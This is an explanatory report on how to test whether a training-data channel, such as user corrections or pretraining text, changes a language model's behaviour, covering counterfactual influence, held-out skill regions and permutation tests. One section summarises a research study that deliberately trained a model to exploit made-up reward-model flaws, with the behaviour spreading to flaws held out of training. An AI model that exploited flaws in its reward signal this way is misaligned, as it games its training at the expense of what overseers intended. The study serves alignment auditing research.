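# How to test whether a training-data channel influences a model

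## What counts as influence on a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers that training sets. A training-data channel is any route by which information from some source (users, graders, documents, other models) enters training. Developers use many channels at once, and the finished model contains no record of which ones shaped it.

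Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each next token, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The text comes through several channels. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public web pages, material from partner companies, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. Some training processes also use synthetic data, which is text generated by models.

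Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. These examples include demonstrations by human trainers and can also include corrections that users write when an answer is wrong.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scorer gives each one a number (the reward), and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. The scorer may be an automatic check, such as a unit test for code, or a second model, called the reward model, trained on people's ratings to predict which answers they prefer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that comes up repeatedly in this report, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient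 Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) calls GRPO the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models. Ratings, rewards and written corrections are all feedback signals, the parts of a channel that evaluate or correct outputs.

### The difference between two models

Influence, in the sense used from here on, is a counterfactual difference. Take the model that the developer trained with the channel, and a second model whose training was the same in every respect except that the channel was absent or carried no information. The influence of the channel is the behaviour of the first minus the behaviour of the second:

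$$I = \mathbb{E}[B(\theta_{\text{with}})] - \mathbb{E}[B(\theta_{\text{without}})]$$

θ stands for a model's weights, and B for a measured behaviour, such as the share of test questions the model answers correctly. 𝔼 is the average over repeated training runs, since two runs of the same recipe differ by chance. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) subtracts in the opposite order, which only flips the sign.

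The formula for influence has no single answer until somebody specifies the behaviour, the change to the data, and the training process that turns the changed data into a second model. Researchers showed this with a logistic regression that classifies pictures of clothing, a model simple enough for exact calculation. Removing a training example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of which examples mattered most, although neither calculation contained a meaningful error. Similarly, for a channel, deleting all user ratings and replacing them with random ratings are different changes, and a developer should expect different numbers from them.

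"All else equal" also covers the length of training. Deleting a large dataset shortens training, so the resulting model might be worse only because it trained for fewer steps. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) controls for this by training the comparison model on the remaining data for the same number of steps.

A channel's influence also depends on what else is in the training data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. For each record, they compared the copies trained on it with those that were not, using loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Training on a record lowered its loss by 1.410 on average if the record was unique, but by only 0.495 if the pool held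 near-duplicates of it. Yet the models reproduced the near-duplicated answers much more closely than the unique ones. A channel can therefore have a small influence even when the model has learned from it, because other data may contain the same information.

The developer normally has only the first model, so somebody must build the second or estimate what it would have done. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) calls retraining large models computationally prohibitive. Researchers therefore use smaller models, rerun only part of training on edited data, as Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues do in *Rewriting History* (2025), or approximate the effect of retraining. The best-known approximation, the influence function, estimates from the finished model how its weights would shift if one example counted slightly more. It takes less compute than retraining, but Li and colleagues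 found that its rankings drift from the exact ones as the change to the data grows, and removing a whole channel is a large change.

### Five links that can each fail

A user's click influences a model only if five things happen: the developer collects the data, the data survives filtering, the data changes the training signal, the signal changes the weights, and the new weights change the behaviour being tested.

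Collection depends on product settings. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve its models, and it excludes material from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user pastes it in. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company excludes business customers' data by default and lets individuals opt out. The help-centre version of that article adds that if a person who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation.

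Filtering then removes some of the data that arrived. OpenAI removes spam, hate speech and adult content from web text and takes steps to find duplicates, while Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* describes automated processes that filter or obfuscate sensitive data. A correction that quotes a customer's name might reach training without the name, or not at all.

Data that survives can still leave the training signal unchanged. GRPO shows this most plainly, because it learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, none is above average and the prompt contributes nothing, even if all the answers are bad. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact size for rewards that are either right or wrong. With G answers of which k are right, the push on the weights is proportional to

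$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

For eight answers, that comes to 0.5 when four are right, about 0.33 when seven are right, and zero when all eight are. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the share of prompts with all-correct answers rose during training, and its reinforcement-learning system discards such prompts and samples others.

Identical rewards within groups may explain why a GRPO run on 30 safety prompts showed no learning in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). The paper's explanation is that the safety instructions in the prompt made it likely that all eight answers to a harmful request would be clean refusals with full marks, but it does not count how many groups had identical rewards.

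A signal can also fail to move the weights because of rounding. Many training programs store weights in bfloat16, a number format with only eight significant bits, so rounding erases any change that is small enough relative to the weight. An update of 0.00001, for example, cannot alter any weight larger than about 0.004. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured this effect in models that control robots. When the program kept no higher-precision copy of the weights, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to the bfloat16 weights at every check. At a low learning rate (the setting that scales each update), one model succeeded on 5.1% of its tasks without the higher-precision copy and on 80.9% with it.

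When training keeps a precise copy of the weights, rounding mostly delays the effect of small updates. In reinforcement learning on language models, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights used for computation stay the same from one step to the next, but small updates add up in the precise copy until they cross a rounding boundary. The delay still slows training. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that bfloat16 needs more training steps than a finer-grained format to reach the same reward. A short experiment could therefore miss an influence that a longer one would find.

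Last, the weights may change without changing the behaviour under test. Another of Singh's robot models, again without a full precise copy and at a low learning rate, reached a training loss of 0.45, while a version stored entirely in bfloat16 got no lower than 0.66. The first model still succeeded on only 4.3% of its tries, so a test of task success would hardly have detected the change. Conversely, at the normal learning rate, success rates differed by 10 points although final losses were similar, at 0.29 and 0.26.

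### Presence and resemblance

People often infer influence without comparing the model to a second one. They conclude that a text shaped the model because it is in the training data, or that an output came from the text because the two are similar. Both inferences have failed in documented cases.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted benchmark questions in pretraining data and kept 10,000 others out for comparison. They measured the length of training in multiples of "Chinchilla", a rule of thumb of roughly 20 training tokens per weight. In a model with 124 million weights trained to twice Chinchilla, accuracy was 18 percentage points higher on questions that appeared 12 times than on the excluded ones. At 15 times Chinchilla, the difference was indistinguishable from statistical noise, even though the questions were still in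 the data, because further training on fresh text had removed the effect. The same happened in a larger model, OLMo-7B, where four exposures raised accuracy by 17 points on average and continuing for 13% of the remaining training time removed 87% of the gain. These results don't make contamination harmless, since larger models gained more from the planted questions when the amount of training text was fixed.

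Resemblance fails for a different reason, which is that a model can complete a passage word for word without having trained on an exact copy of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. A stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, reduced the figure to about 1%. Near-duplicates and short overlapping fragments explained many of the completions that remained after exact copies were deleted, and other passages were predictable, like a counting sequence. Software licences are a natural example of such text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment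 on another model, found many licences among the passages that model had memorised.

### Training and the prompt

Information can also change an answer without changing the model's weights. The prompt is everything the model receives when it answers: the user's question, the earlier conversation, any documents, and stored notes about the user that the product inserts. If a user writes "use metric units" and the next reply uses them, the prompt caused the change. The effect ends when the text leaves the prompt, and it doesn't affect other users' answers.

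Measuring this kind of influence takes little compute, because the same model is used throughout and doesn't need retraining. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes recording an answer with all the information present, removing one piece, sampling several new answers, and checking whether they differ from the first.

A chat assistant with a memory feature may appear to have learned from last month's correction through training when the product has only pasted a note about it into the prompt. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's Temporary Chat neither uses nor creates memories, so it removes that source of influence. Any test of influence through training has to start from a fresh conversation with no stored notes.

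### A running example and its statistics

The following example is invented, as are all its figures. A company runs an assistant for office work. Its users can write a correction under any answer ("the formula should skip blank rows"), and in one year they write 60,000 of them. The company sorts its tasks into twelve skill regions, meaning sets of related tasks, with 5,000 corrections in each:

- spreadsheet formulas, database queries, Python debugging and date arithmetic
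- unit conversion, invoice checking, meeting summaries and contract summaries
- translation into Spanish, customer emails, citation formatting and travel planning

Staff turn some of the corrections into fine-tuning examples for the next model, with the corrected answer as the target. The rest become comparisons between the corrected and original answers, which are used to train a reward model for the next model's training. The developer tests every model on 500 fresh tasks per region, 6,000 in all, each in a new conversation. The old model gets 62% right and the new one 68%, and the developer wants to know whether the corrections caused any of the improvement.

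The six-point difference does not show how much the corrections contributed, because the new model also had newer web text and a longer run of reinforcement learning. Each of these is a confounder, meaning another difference between the models that could itself have changed the result. Suppose the developer retrains the new model without the corrections, keeping everything else the same, and that version gets 66%. The estimated influence of the corrections is then two points. The versions with and without the corrections are the two arms of the experiment. An arm is one condition together with all the training runs that share it.

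Experimenters usually protect against confounders by randomising, which means letting chance decide what receives the channel. Meeus and colleagues, for example, put each record into each model's training set with probability one half, so nothing about a record could affect whether a model trained on it.

A two-point difference could still be due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the channel had no influence. It is about 0.02 if we treat the two scores as independent samples of 6,000 tasks. This does not mean there is a 2% chance that the corrections had no effect.

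A confidence interval gives a range of influences that fit the data. If an experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. In the example, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. Singh's robot experiments show why the interval is worth reporting. He decided in advance to call a gap large only if it reached 10 points. One gap was 10.2 points, with an interval from 7.1 to 13.3, and he notes that it could have fallen on either side of the threshold.

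Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an influence of a given size if it exists. For a true influence of two points, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the power is about 64% with all 6,000 tasks but about 10% with the 500 tasks of a single region. If the developer looked only at spreadsheet formulas and found no significant difference, they would learn very little about whether the corrections work there. Bordt and colleagues had the same problem. Inserting a question once often moved accuracy by only one or two points, which was within their margin of error, so they inserted each question at least four times.

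All these figures for the assistant reflect only chance variation in which tasks were in the test, but training also varies by chance. When Singh repeated one run with the same recipe and random seed on a different graphics card, the success rate fell from 52.2% to 48.2%. That four-point drop is larger than the two-point difference the developer hopes to attribute to the corrections.

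## Withholding the channel from some skills

If a developer compares a model that had the channel with one that did not, the difference may come from an accident of training, like the four-point drop Singh got when he changed graphics cards. The developer can reduce that risk by withholding the channel from some skills and keeping it for others within one training run. An accident that raises or lowers the model's overall performance then affects both groups of skills, and much of it cancels when the developer subtracts one group's improvement from the other's. The design also shows whether the model improves most on the subjects the data covers. If corrections to spreadsheet formulas help with spreadsheet formulas more than with travel planning, a general benefit of extra training is a poor explanation.

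### From twelve regions to one number

The developer needs a set of skill regions with a test for each, and the invented office assistant already has twelve. Six keep their 5,000 corrections each and are the treated regions. The other six lose their corrections and become the held-out skill regions.

The developer has to randomly choose which six skills to hold out. A developer who picked by hand might hold out skills that had already stopped improving, and the other skills would then improve more even if the corrections did nothing.

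After removing 30,000 corrections, the developer replaces them with neutral data, which carries no information from the channel. The replacements have the same length in tokens and go at the same points in the training order. One option is to use the starting model's own answers to the same user requests. These keep the topic and volume the same but contain little that the model could not already produce.

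Training then begins from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. The developer tests all twelve regions on the checkpoint and again on the finished model. Suppose that a small test model, not the assistant itself, gives these invented scores:

| Region | Corrections | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formulas | kept | 52% | 63% | 11 |
| Database queries | kept | 55% | 65% | 10 |
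| Invoice checking | kept | 59% | 68% | 9 |
| Contract summaries | kept | 63% | 71% | 8 |
| Translation into Spanish | kept | 73% | 79% | 6 |
| Travel planning | kept | 58% | 62% | 4 |
| Python debugging | withheld | 54% | 61% | 7 |
| Date arithmetic | withheld | 58% | 64% | 6 |
| Unit conversion | withheld | 81% | 86% | 5 |
| Meeting summaries | withheld | 68% | 73% | 5 |
| Customer emails | withheld | 65% | 69% | 4 |
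| Citation formatting | withheld | 58% | 61% | 3 |

The final scores alone would mislead. The treated regions end at 68% on average and the held-out regions at 69%, as if the corrections had done slight harm. But the draw happened to hold out the easier regions, which started at 64% against 60%. The standard remedy is the difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels:

$$D = (\bar{Y}_{T}^{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{T}^{\text{before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{H}^{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{H}^{\text{before}})$$

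Ȳ is average accuracy, T is the treated regions, and H is the held-out regions. Here D = (68 − 60) − (69 − 64) = 8 − 5 = 3 points. We can attribute those 3 points to the corrections only if we assume that both groups would have gained equally without any corrections. Random assignment makes this true on average over many draws, but not in every draw.

A permutation test measures how easily an unlucky draw could have produced the 3 points. There are 924 ways to pick six regions from twelve:

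$$\binom{12}{6} = 924$$

If the corrections had no effect on any region, each region's gain would have been the same in either group. The developer can therefore relabel the regions in all 924 possible ways, recompute D each time, and count how often it is at least 3 points. With the gains in the table, this happens in 23 labellings, including the real one, so the one-sided p-value is 23/924, or about 0.025.

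The smallest possible p-value is 1/924, about 0.001, which occurs when the real assignment gives a larger D than every other assignment. With fewer regions, this minimum rises quickly, to 1/70 with eight regions (four held out) and 1/20 with six (three held out). With six regions, even a perfect separation would not get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test counts regions, not tasks, because the developer assigned regions at random. Treating the 6,000 test tasks as independent would assume 6,000 random assignments, when there were only twelve. The whole experiment is also worth repeating, with a new random assignment of regions for each training run.

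### When the held-out regions improve too

The held-out regions gained 5 points without any corrections of their own. The neutral data and the extra training may explain the gain, or the corrections to database queries may have taught the model something that also helps with debugging Python. The second explanation is spillover, a change in a held-out region caused by channel data about other regions.

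Nothing in the table can separate the two explanations. The developer needs another arm, in which the model starts from the same checkpoint and trains for the same number of steps, but with neutral data in place of all 60,000 corrections. Suppose this model gains 1 point on average, in both groups of regions. Then:

- The treated regions gained 8 − 1 = 7 points from the corrections.
- The held-out regions gained 5 − 1 = 4 points from spillover.
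- The contrast within the one model is 7 − 4 = 3 points.

The contrast of 3 is calculated correctly, but it measures less than the developer asked about. It includes only the extra benefit of having corrections in a skill's own region, beyond what spreads from elsewhere. If the corrections had taught something entirely general, both groups would have gained 8 points and the contrast would have been zero, even though the channel had a 7-point effect. With harmful spillover, where training on some skills makes the model worse at the rest, the contrast would exaggerate the benefit.

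In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues report a case in which the held-out behaviours rose more than the trained ones. They made up 52 flaws of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on 522,670 synthetic documents that describe these flaws as real. Then they used fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of them, and held out the other five.

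Holding them out took some care. One held-out flaw was a preference for colour words in Spanish answers, so the researchers removed every Spanish answer from the fine-tuning examples, whether or not it mentioned a colour. They did the same for the other four flaws and also dropped examples in which the model admitted what it was doing, which left 74,177 of 98,211. The reward in reinforcement learning ignored the five held-out flaws. At each stage the researchers measured how often the model exploited a flaw, as a share of the answers where it could have done so:

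| Stage | 47 trained flaws | 5 held-out flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

After the document stage, the rate of trained flaws rose by 16 points and the rate of held-out flaws by 25. Taken at face value, the difference-in-differences of −9 points would mean that the training discouraged the behaviour it rewarded. The margins of error on these rates are two to four points, so measurement error is unlikely to explain all of the gap. Because only five flaws were held out, some of the gap may reflect which five they were, although two other splits into 47 trained and 5 held-out flaws gave qualitatively similar results.

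Another arm of the experiment showed that the spillover came from the documents. When Marks and colleagues skipped them and ran the rest of the training, the model exploited flaws at substantially lower rates. The documents had supplied information about the five flaws even though examples of them were withheld. A developer who withholds examples of a skill from one channel should therefore check what the other channels contain about it. Deployed systems can also show spillover, as when a verbal habit spreads beyond the setting where training rewarded it.

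### Measuring how far it spreads

Spillover probably depends on similarity. Python debugging resembles database queries more than citation formatting does, and in the table it gained 7 points while citation formatting gained 3. A developer can therefore set aside buffer regions, which lose the channel like the held-out ones but stay out of the main comparison. If Python debugging and date arithmetic serve as buffers between the technical skills and the rest, the remaining held-out regions give a cleaner baseline. Measuring the buffers also helps show whether spillover fades with distance. It does if the buffers gain more than distant regions, and both gain more than they do in the model without the channel.

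Buffers reduce the number of units available for randomization, and so does the related remedy of assigning similar regions as a block. If the developer pairs the twelve regions into six blocks and draws lots for the blocks, similar skills always get the same assignment, and less leaks between the regions with the channel and those without it. But only 20 assignments remain, so the permutation test again can't give a p-value below 0.05. The developer also has to name the buffers and blocks before training, based on what the tasks involve, because anyone who has seen the final gains can always find a plausible story about which skills are neighbours.

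Varying the share of treated regions helps show whether corrections for some regions affect the others. The developer trains separate arms with none, three, six, nine and all twelve regions treated, again choosing the regions by lot. Suppose the regions still held out gain 1 point when no region has corrections, 3 points when three do, 5 when six do and 6 when nine do. This rise is hard to explain except by spillover from the growing number of treated regions. Spillover is also why the 7-point effect doesn't measure the influence of the whole channel. The 7 points include spillover to each treated region from the other five, but with all twelve treated, each would receive it from the other eleven. The whole channel's influence is the difference between the arm with all the corrections and the arm with none.

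### The same problem in product experiments

Internet companies ran into a version of spillover well before they trained chatbots on user feedback. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to version A or version B of a system and compares the results. If both versions keep retraining on a shared pool of user data, each version learns partly from the behaviour of the other's users.

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) defines the effect a company wants to measure as the outcome if everybody had the new version minus the outcome if everybody had the old one. This corresponds to the all-corrections arm minus the no-corrections arm, and an ordinary A/B test contains neither arm. Si simulated a video site that ranks videos by a weighted sum of the predicted chance that a user finishes the video and the predicted watch time. The two versions used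 different weights. Si ran 100 tests with 1.28 million users each and compared several ways of training the prediction models.

With pooled data, the tests misjudged the effect on the share of short videos by 1.8 percentage points on average. Training a separate model for each version, using only data from that version's users, reduced this bias to 0.3 points but raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.2 to 1.5 points.

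Si also compared two identical versions, so that any significant difference was a false alarm. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm in about 5% of tests. When the two arms had separate training data, it raised one in 94% of tests for the share of short videos, 65% for viewing time and 60% for finishing rates. This is probably because the test counted hundreds of thousands of users per arm, while each arm had just one trained model, and two models trained on different data differ by chance. Counting test tasks instead of regions or training runs would be the same error.

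Si's own method keeps the pooled data but weights each record by how likely it was to come from the version in question, using another model to estimate that likelihood. This method had the lowest bias in the simulation, 0.2 points for short videos, but 45% of tests on that measure still produced false alarms.

Separating the data also leaves each version with less to learn from. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that this hurts most when the company tries the new version on a small fraction of users. Si's simulation supports this. When only 20% of users had the new version, the size of the bias from separate training rose from 0.3 to 1.9 points, slightly more than the 1.7 points from pooling. The new version looked different partly because its model had seen a quarter as much data as the old version's.

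Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, describe how to keep the comparison fair by using two equally small arms and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. They also looked for interference in a real experiment on a large recommendation system, which assigned whole countries either to the old algorithm or to a new one that promoted recently published material. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, users engaged more with the promoted material in those where past viewing closely matched that of the treated countries. This is consistent with data crossing from one arm to the other. But the overlap between countries was not randomised, so countries with high overlap may have differed in other ways too.

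A stricter check requires a model that has never learned from the other arm. *BAFF* (2026) creates one for systems that bid on online advertisements. A reference model first handles all the traffic, until its training data contain no records produced by other models. Five frozen models, including the reference, then each take a fifth of the traffic and generate a mixed log, and a last stage compares models side by side. The reference model serves as the arm without the channel. A chatbot company that gave two assistants to separate groups of users, then trained both on everybody's corrections, would need a similar reference model.

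### Editing a stretch of pretraining

Corrections usually arrive with a label that says which task they belong to. Pretraining text does not, so withholding a region from pretraining means first finding the documents that bear on it. Nadkarni and colleagues give a four-step procedure for this:

1. Select the test items. For facts, these are questions that the model first answered correctly at a certain checkpoint and kept answering correctly at later ones.
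2. Match documents to the items, within the batch of training data just before that checkpoint.
3. Alter those documents, either by editing words or by swapping in unrelated documents.
4. Go back to the previous checkpoint and retrain on the altered batch, with every other document in its original place and the same learning rates as before.

They used the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints. They retrained the smaller model for 500 steps and the larger for 150, a tiny part of full pretraining. Over 96% of the replacement documents had exactly as many tokens as the ones they replaced, so the volume of text stayed nearly the same.

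Their opening case study concerned simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The researchers replaced the documents that mention both names in any of the chosen facts, such as "Paris" and "France", which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of a batch. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that kind of fact. When the researchers instead replaced every document that mentions either name, 17% to 44% of the batch, the model did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on all other facts hardly changed, which is the equivalent of stable scores in regions that the experiment left alone. In the reverse experiment, moving relevant documents forward from the next batch made the model learn facts earlier, although not all of them.

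For gender bias, the researchers edited documents rather than removing them. They selected pairs of sentences in which the model interpreted the pronoun correctly when it matched a profession's stereotype and incorrectly when it did not. In documents that mention those professions, they changed "he" to "she" or the reverse. The edits affected 4.5% to 12.1% of documents but at most 0.7% of tokens. The bias shrank in both models, for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions. Because almost all the text remained, a loss of data or a change of topic probably does not explain the result. However, the samples were small, ranging from 18 to 91 sentence pairs.

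The last case study used multiple-choice exam questions, which often have no pair of names to search for. The researchers ranked documents with two search methods, one that compares words (BM25) and one that compares numerical summaries of meaning (DPR). They replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question. The percentages are accuracy on the chosen questions, averaged over three runs:

| Question set and model size | Same data again | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced |
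|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| SciQ, 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ, 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Replacing the documents lowered accuracy in every row, so the documents influenced the answers. The drops are larger for BM25, but BM25 also replaced more text in each row, so we can't conclude from the table alone that it finds better documents.

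No score fell near the 25% to 28% that a simple baseline achieves. Some of the remaining knowledge probably came from earlier batches, which the researchers had left untouched. The model may also have combined facts from several documents, none of which contains the answer alone. The matching was also poor. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the top matches, and it rated 10% to 61% of them as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the question set and method. It rated 40% to 92% as at least on the right topic. GPT-5's judgements agreed only moderately with a researcher's. Much of the replaced text was therefore irrelevant, and the researchers acknowledge that the searches may have missed documents that state the fact. The drops in accuracy are best read as the influence of the documents that the searches found, which may be well below the influence of all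 the training data on the subject.

### Removing a whole topic

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, withheld a topic from all of pretraining instead of a short stretch. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about hazardous biology. A strict version of their filter dropped every document that contained at least two words from a list of suspect terms, or 8.42% of the main training text. A milder version differed in the last stage of training, where a small classifier checked the flagged documents and the researchers removed only the 4.96% that it classified as on the topic.

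In the milder version, the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific writing about the same. The filtered models also repeated a little of their remaining data so that they trained on 550 billion tokens, the same as the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on unrelated skills to see whether the removal had damaged anything else. They used 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, leaving out the biological ones, and tests of everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and choosing sensible continuations (HellaSwag). They found no apparent loss overall. They scored high-school and college biology separately because it is close to the removed topic and a developer would want to keep that knowledge. A developer would want the same checks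 for held-out regions, some near the withheld skill and some far from it.

Measuring the removed knowledge was harder. Picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of the topic, compared with 25% for chance, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also made a version in which the model scores each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than chance. Test-taking tricks may explain part of their above-chance score.

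Such tricks can look like spillover. If corrections in the treated regions made the office assistant better at guessing what a grader wants, its scores would rise in the held-out regions even if its skills there had not improved. *Deep Ignorance* is strong evidence that withholding a topic can remove knowledge of it and leave other skills intact. It can't support a permutation test, because the researchers chose its one topic for its risks rather than at random from a list.

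### Other explanations for a gap

Comparing changes in score only partly corrects for differences in difficulty between regions. A region that starts at 96% can gain at most 4 points, however good its corrections are. If the draw puts several such regions in the held-out group, the contrast will look like an effect of the channel even though the ceiling caused it. The best solution is to use harder test tasks. The developer can also measure gains in odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers. A 10-point rise from 50% to 60% and a 3-point rise from 90% to about 93% both multiply the odds by 1.5. If the sign of the contrast depends on which scale the developer uses, the result is too fragile to rely on.

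The developer can also prevent much of the imbalance by pairing regions with similar starting scores and tossing a coin within each pair. Six pairs give 64 possible assignments, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/64, about 0.016. The arm without the channel also helps, because the developer can compare each region's gain with the same region's gain in a model that received no corrections.

Leaky filters make influence look smaller. Suppose there is no spillover, the corrections raise scores by 7 points, and one in five withheld corrections slips through because the sorting program filed it under the wrong region. If the effect is proportional to the amount of data, the held-out regions gain 1.4 points from their own corrections and the contrast shrinks to 5.6, just as it could with spillover. Arms with different shares of treated regions can help distinguish the two, since spillover should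 grow as more regions are treated, while the leak into a given region stays roughly constant. Reading a random sample is more direct. If the developer reads 300 random items from the filtered data and finds no correction about a held-out skill, such corrections very likely make up less than 1% of that data.

A filter that removes too much causes the opposite error. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much, which suited their purpose, but in a test of influence the held-out regions would then lose ordinary text on the subject along with the channel. Token counts do not reveal this loss. If the developer replaces spreadsheet corrections with an equal amount of celebrity news, the model also loses practice with spreadsheets, so part of the gap would appear even if the corrections were worthless. The developer can avoid this by using the starting model's answers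 to the same requests as replacements, or flagged documents that a second check has cleared.

Choosing the regions after seeing the results can produce a gap even if the channel has no effect. If the developer put the six largest of the twelve gains in the table in one group, the contrast would be 4 points, which is larger than the real one. The same gains would produce that contrast even if no region had received a correction. The developer should write down the regions, the draw, the buffers and the measure of success before training starts.

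Nadkarni and colleagues avoided a less obvious form of this error. They selected exam questions that the model had answered correctly at the checkpoint, so its accuracy there was 100% by construction. When they reran the same stretch of training on unchanged data, accuracy on those questions was only 78% to 90%, because some of the original correct answers had been luck. They therefore compared the altered run with these reruns. Comparing it with the original checkpoint would have wrongly attributed 10 to 22 points of lost accuracy to the missing documents.

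## Coarsening the signal until its effect disappears

Withholding corrections shows whether the channel matters, but it simultaneously removes the user's explanation, the kind of mistake, and the fact that the answer was wrong. To find out which of these changes the model, a developer can keep every example and make its signal less detailed in steps. This produces a coarsening ladder, a series of versions of the signal, each computed from the one before. The developer trains a separate arm on each version and looks for the step at which the channel's effect disappears.

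### Five versions of one correction

Take the office assistant and the correction "the formula should skip blank rows". Staff draw up a list of 16 error types and sort them into four groups of four. One group contains complaints about tone and layout, and staff count answers with only those faults as right. The ladder then looks like this:

| Version | What remains of the example | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
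| Written correction | "The formula should skip blank rows" | at least 4 bits |
| One of 16 error types | Overlooked special case | 4 bits |
| One of 4 groups | Faulty result | 2 bits |
| Right or wrong | Wrong | 0.81 bits |
| Constant | Feedback received | 0 bits |

All the arms have to use the signal in the same way, because otherwise the developer would be comparing training methods. One solution is an editing model, a separate language model whose weights stay fixed. It receives the user's request, the original answer and one version of the feedback, and rewrites the answer. The rewritten answers become the fine-tuning targets. The constant arm is the baseline for measuring influence, because the editing model gets the same two words every time and any improvement comes from its own ability.

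Entropy, the last column of the table, measures how unpredictable a signal is. A signal that takes value *i* with probability pᵢ has an entropy of

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

If the 16 types are equally common, this comes to log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and four equally common groups give 2 bits. A verdict of right or wrong has at most 1 bit, which it reaches only if half the answers are right. In the table a quarter are right, which gives 0.81 bits. If 90% were right, the entropy would be

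$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

because anyone who always guessed "right" would already be correct nine times out of ten. A constant has zero entropy.

These entropy figures are upper limits on mutual information, the amount by which knowing the signal reduces uncertainty about something else, such as what the user needed. Mutual information is what matters for training, and it can be far smaller than the signal's entropy. For example, a code that staff picked at random from the 16 types would also have 4 bits of entropy, but it would contain no information about the answer.

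### Information can only fall, but performance can rise

A standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, guarantees that the ladder runs downhill. Let X be what the user needed, Y one version of the feedback, and Z the next version, computed from Y. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where I is mutual information. No calculation on the error type can recover what the written correction contained and the type does not. The guarantee fails if somebody adds knowledge along the way. If an expert assigned the error types by checking the original answers again, a type might contain something that the user never wrote, and a better result with types than with text would then have an obvious explanation.

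The inequality limits the available information, but a training run never uses all of it. Written corrections contain typing errors, personal tastes and mistaken claims. An editing model that follows them faithfully will copy these faults into the training targets, while one given only the error type has to generate its own correction, which may be better. So the score can go up as the signal gets coarser, even if there is no mistake in the experiment.

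Coarsening also differs from two other ways of weakening a signal, adding errors and using fewer examples. A coarse label is still true. Suppose a developer has right-or-wrong labels, half of them "right", and flips 11% at random. This cuts the information each label carries about the true label from 1 bit to about 0.5, although the entropy is still 1 bit. But the model also trains on false labels, so a lower score could come from those labels or from the lost information.

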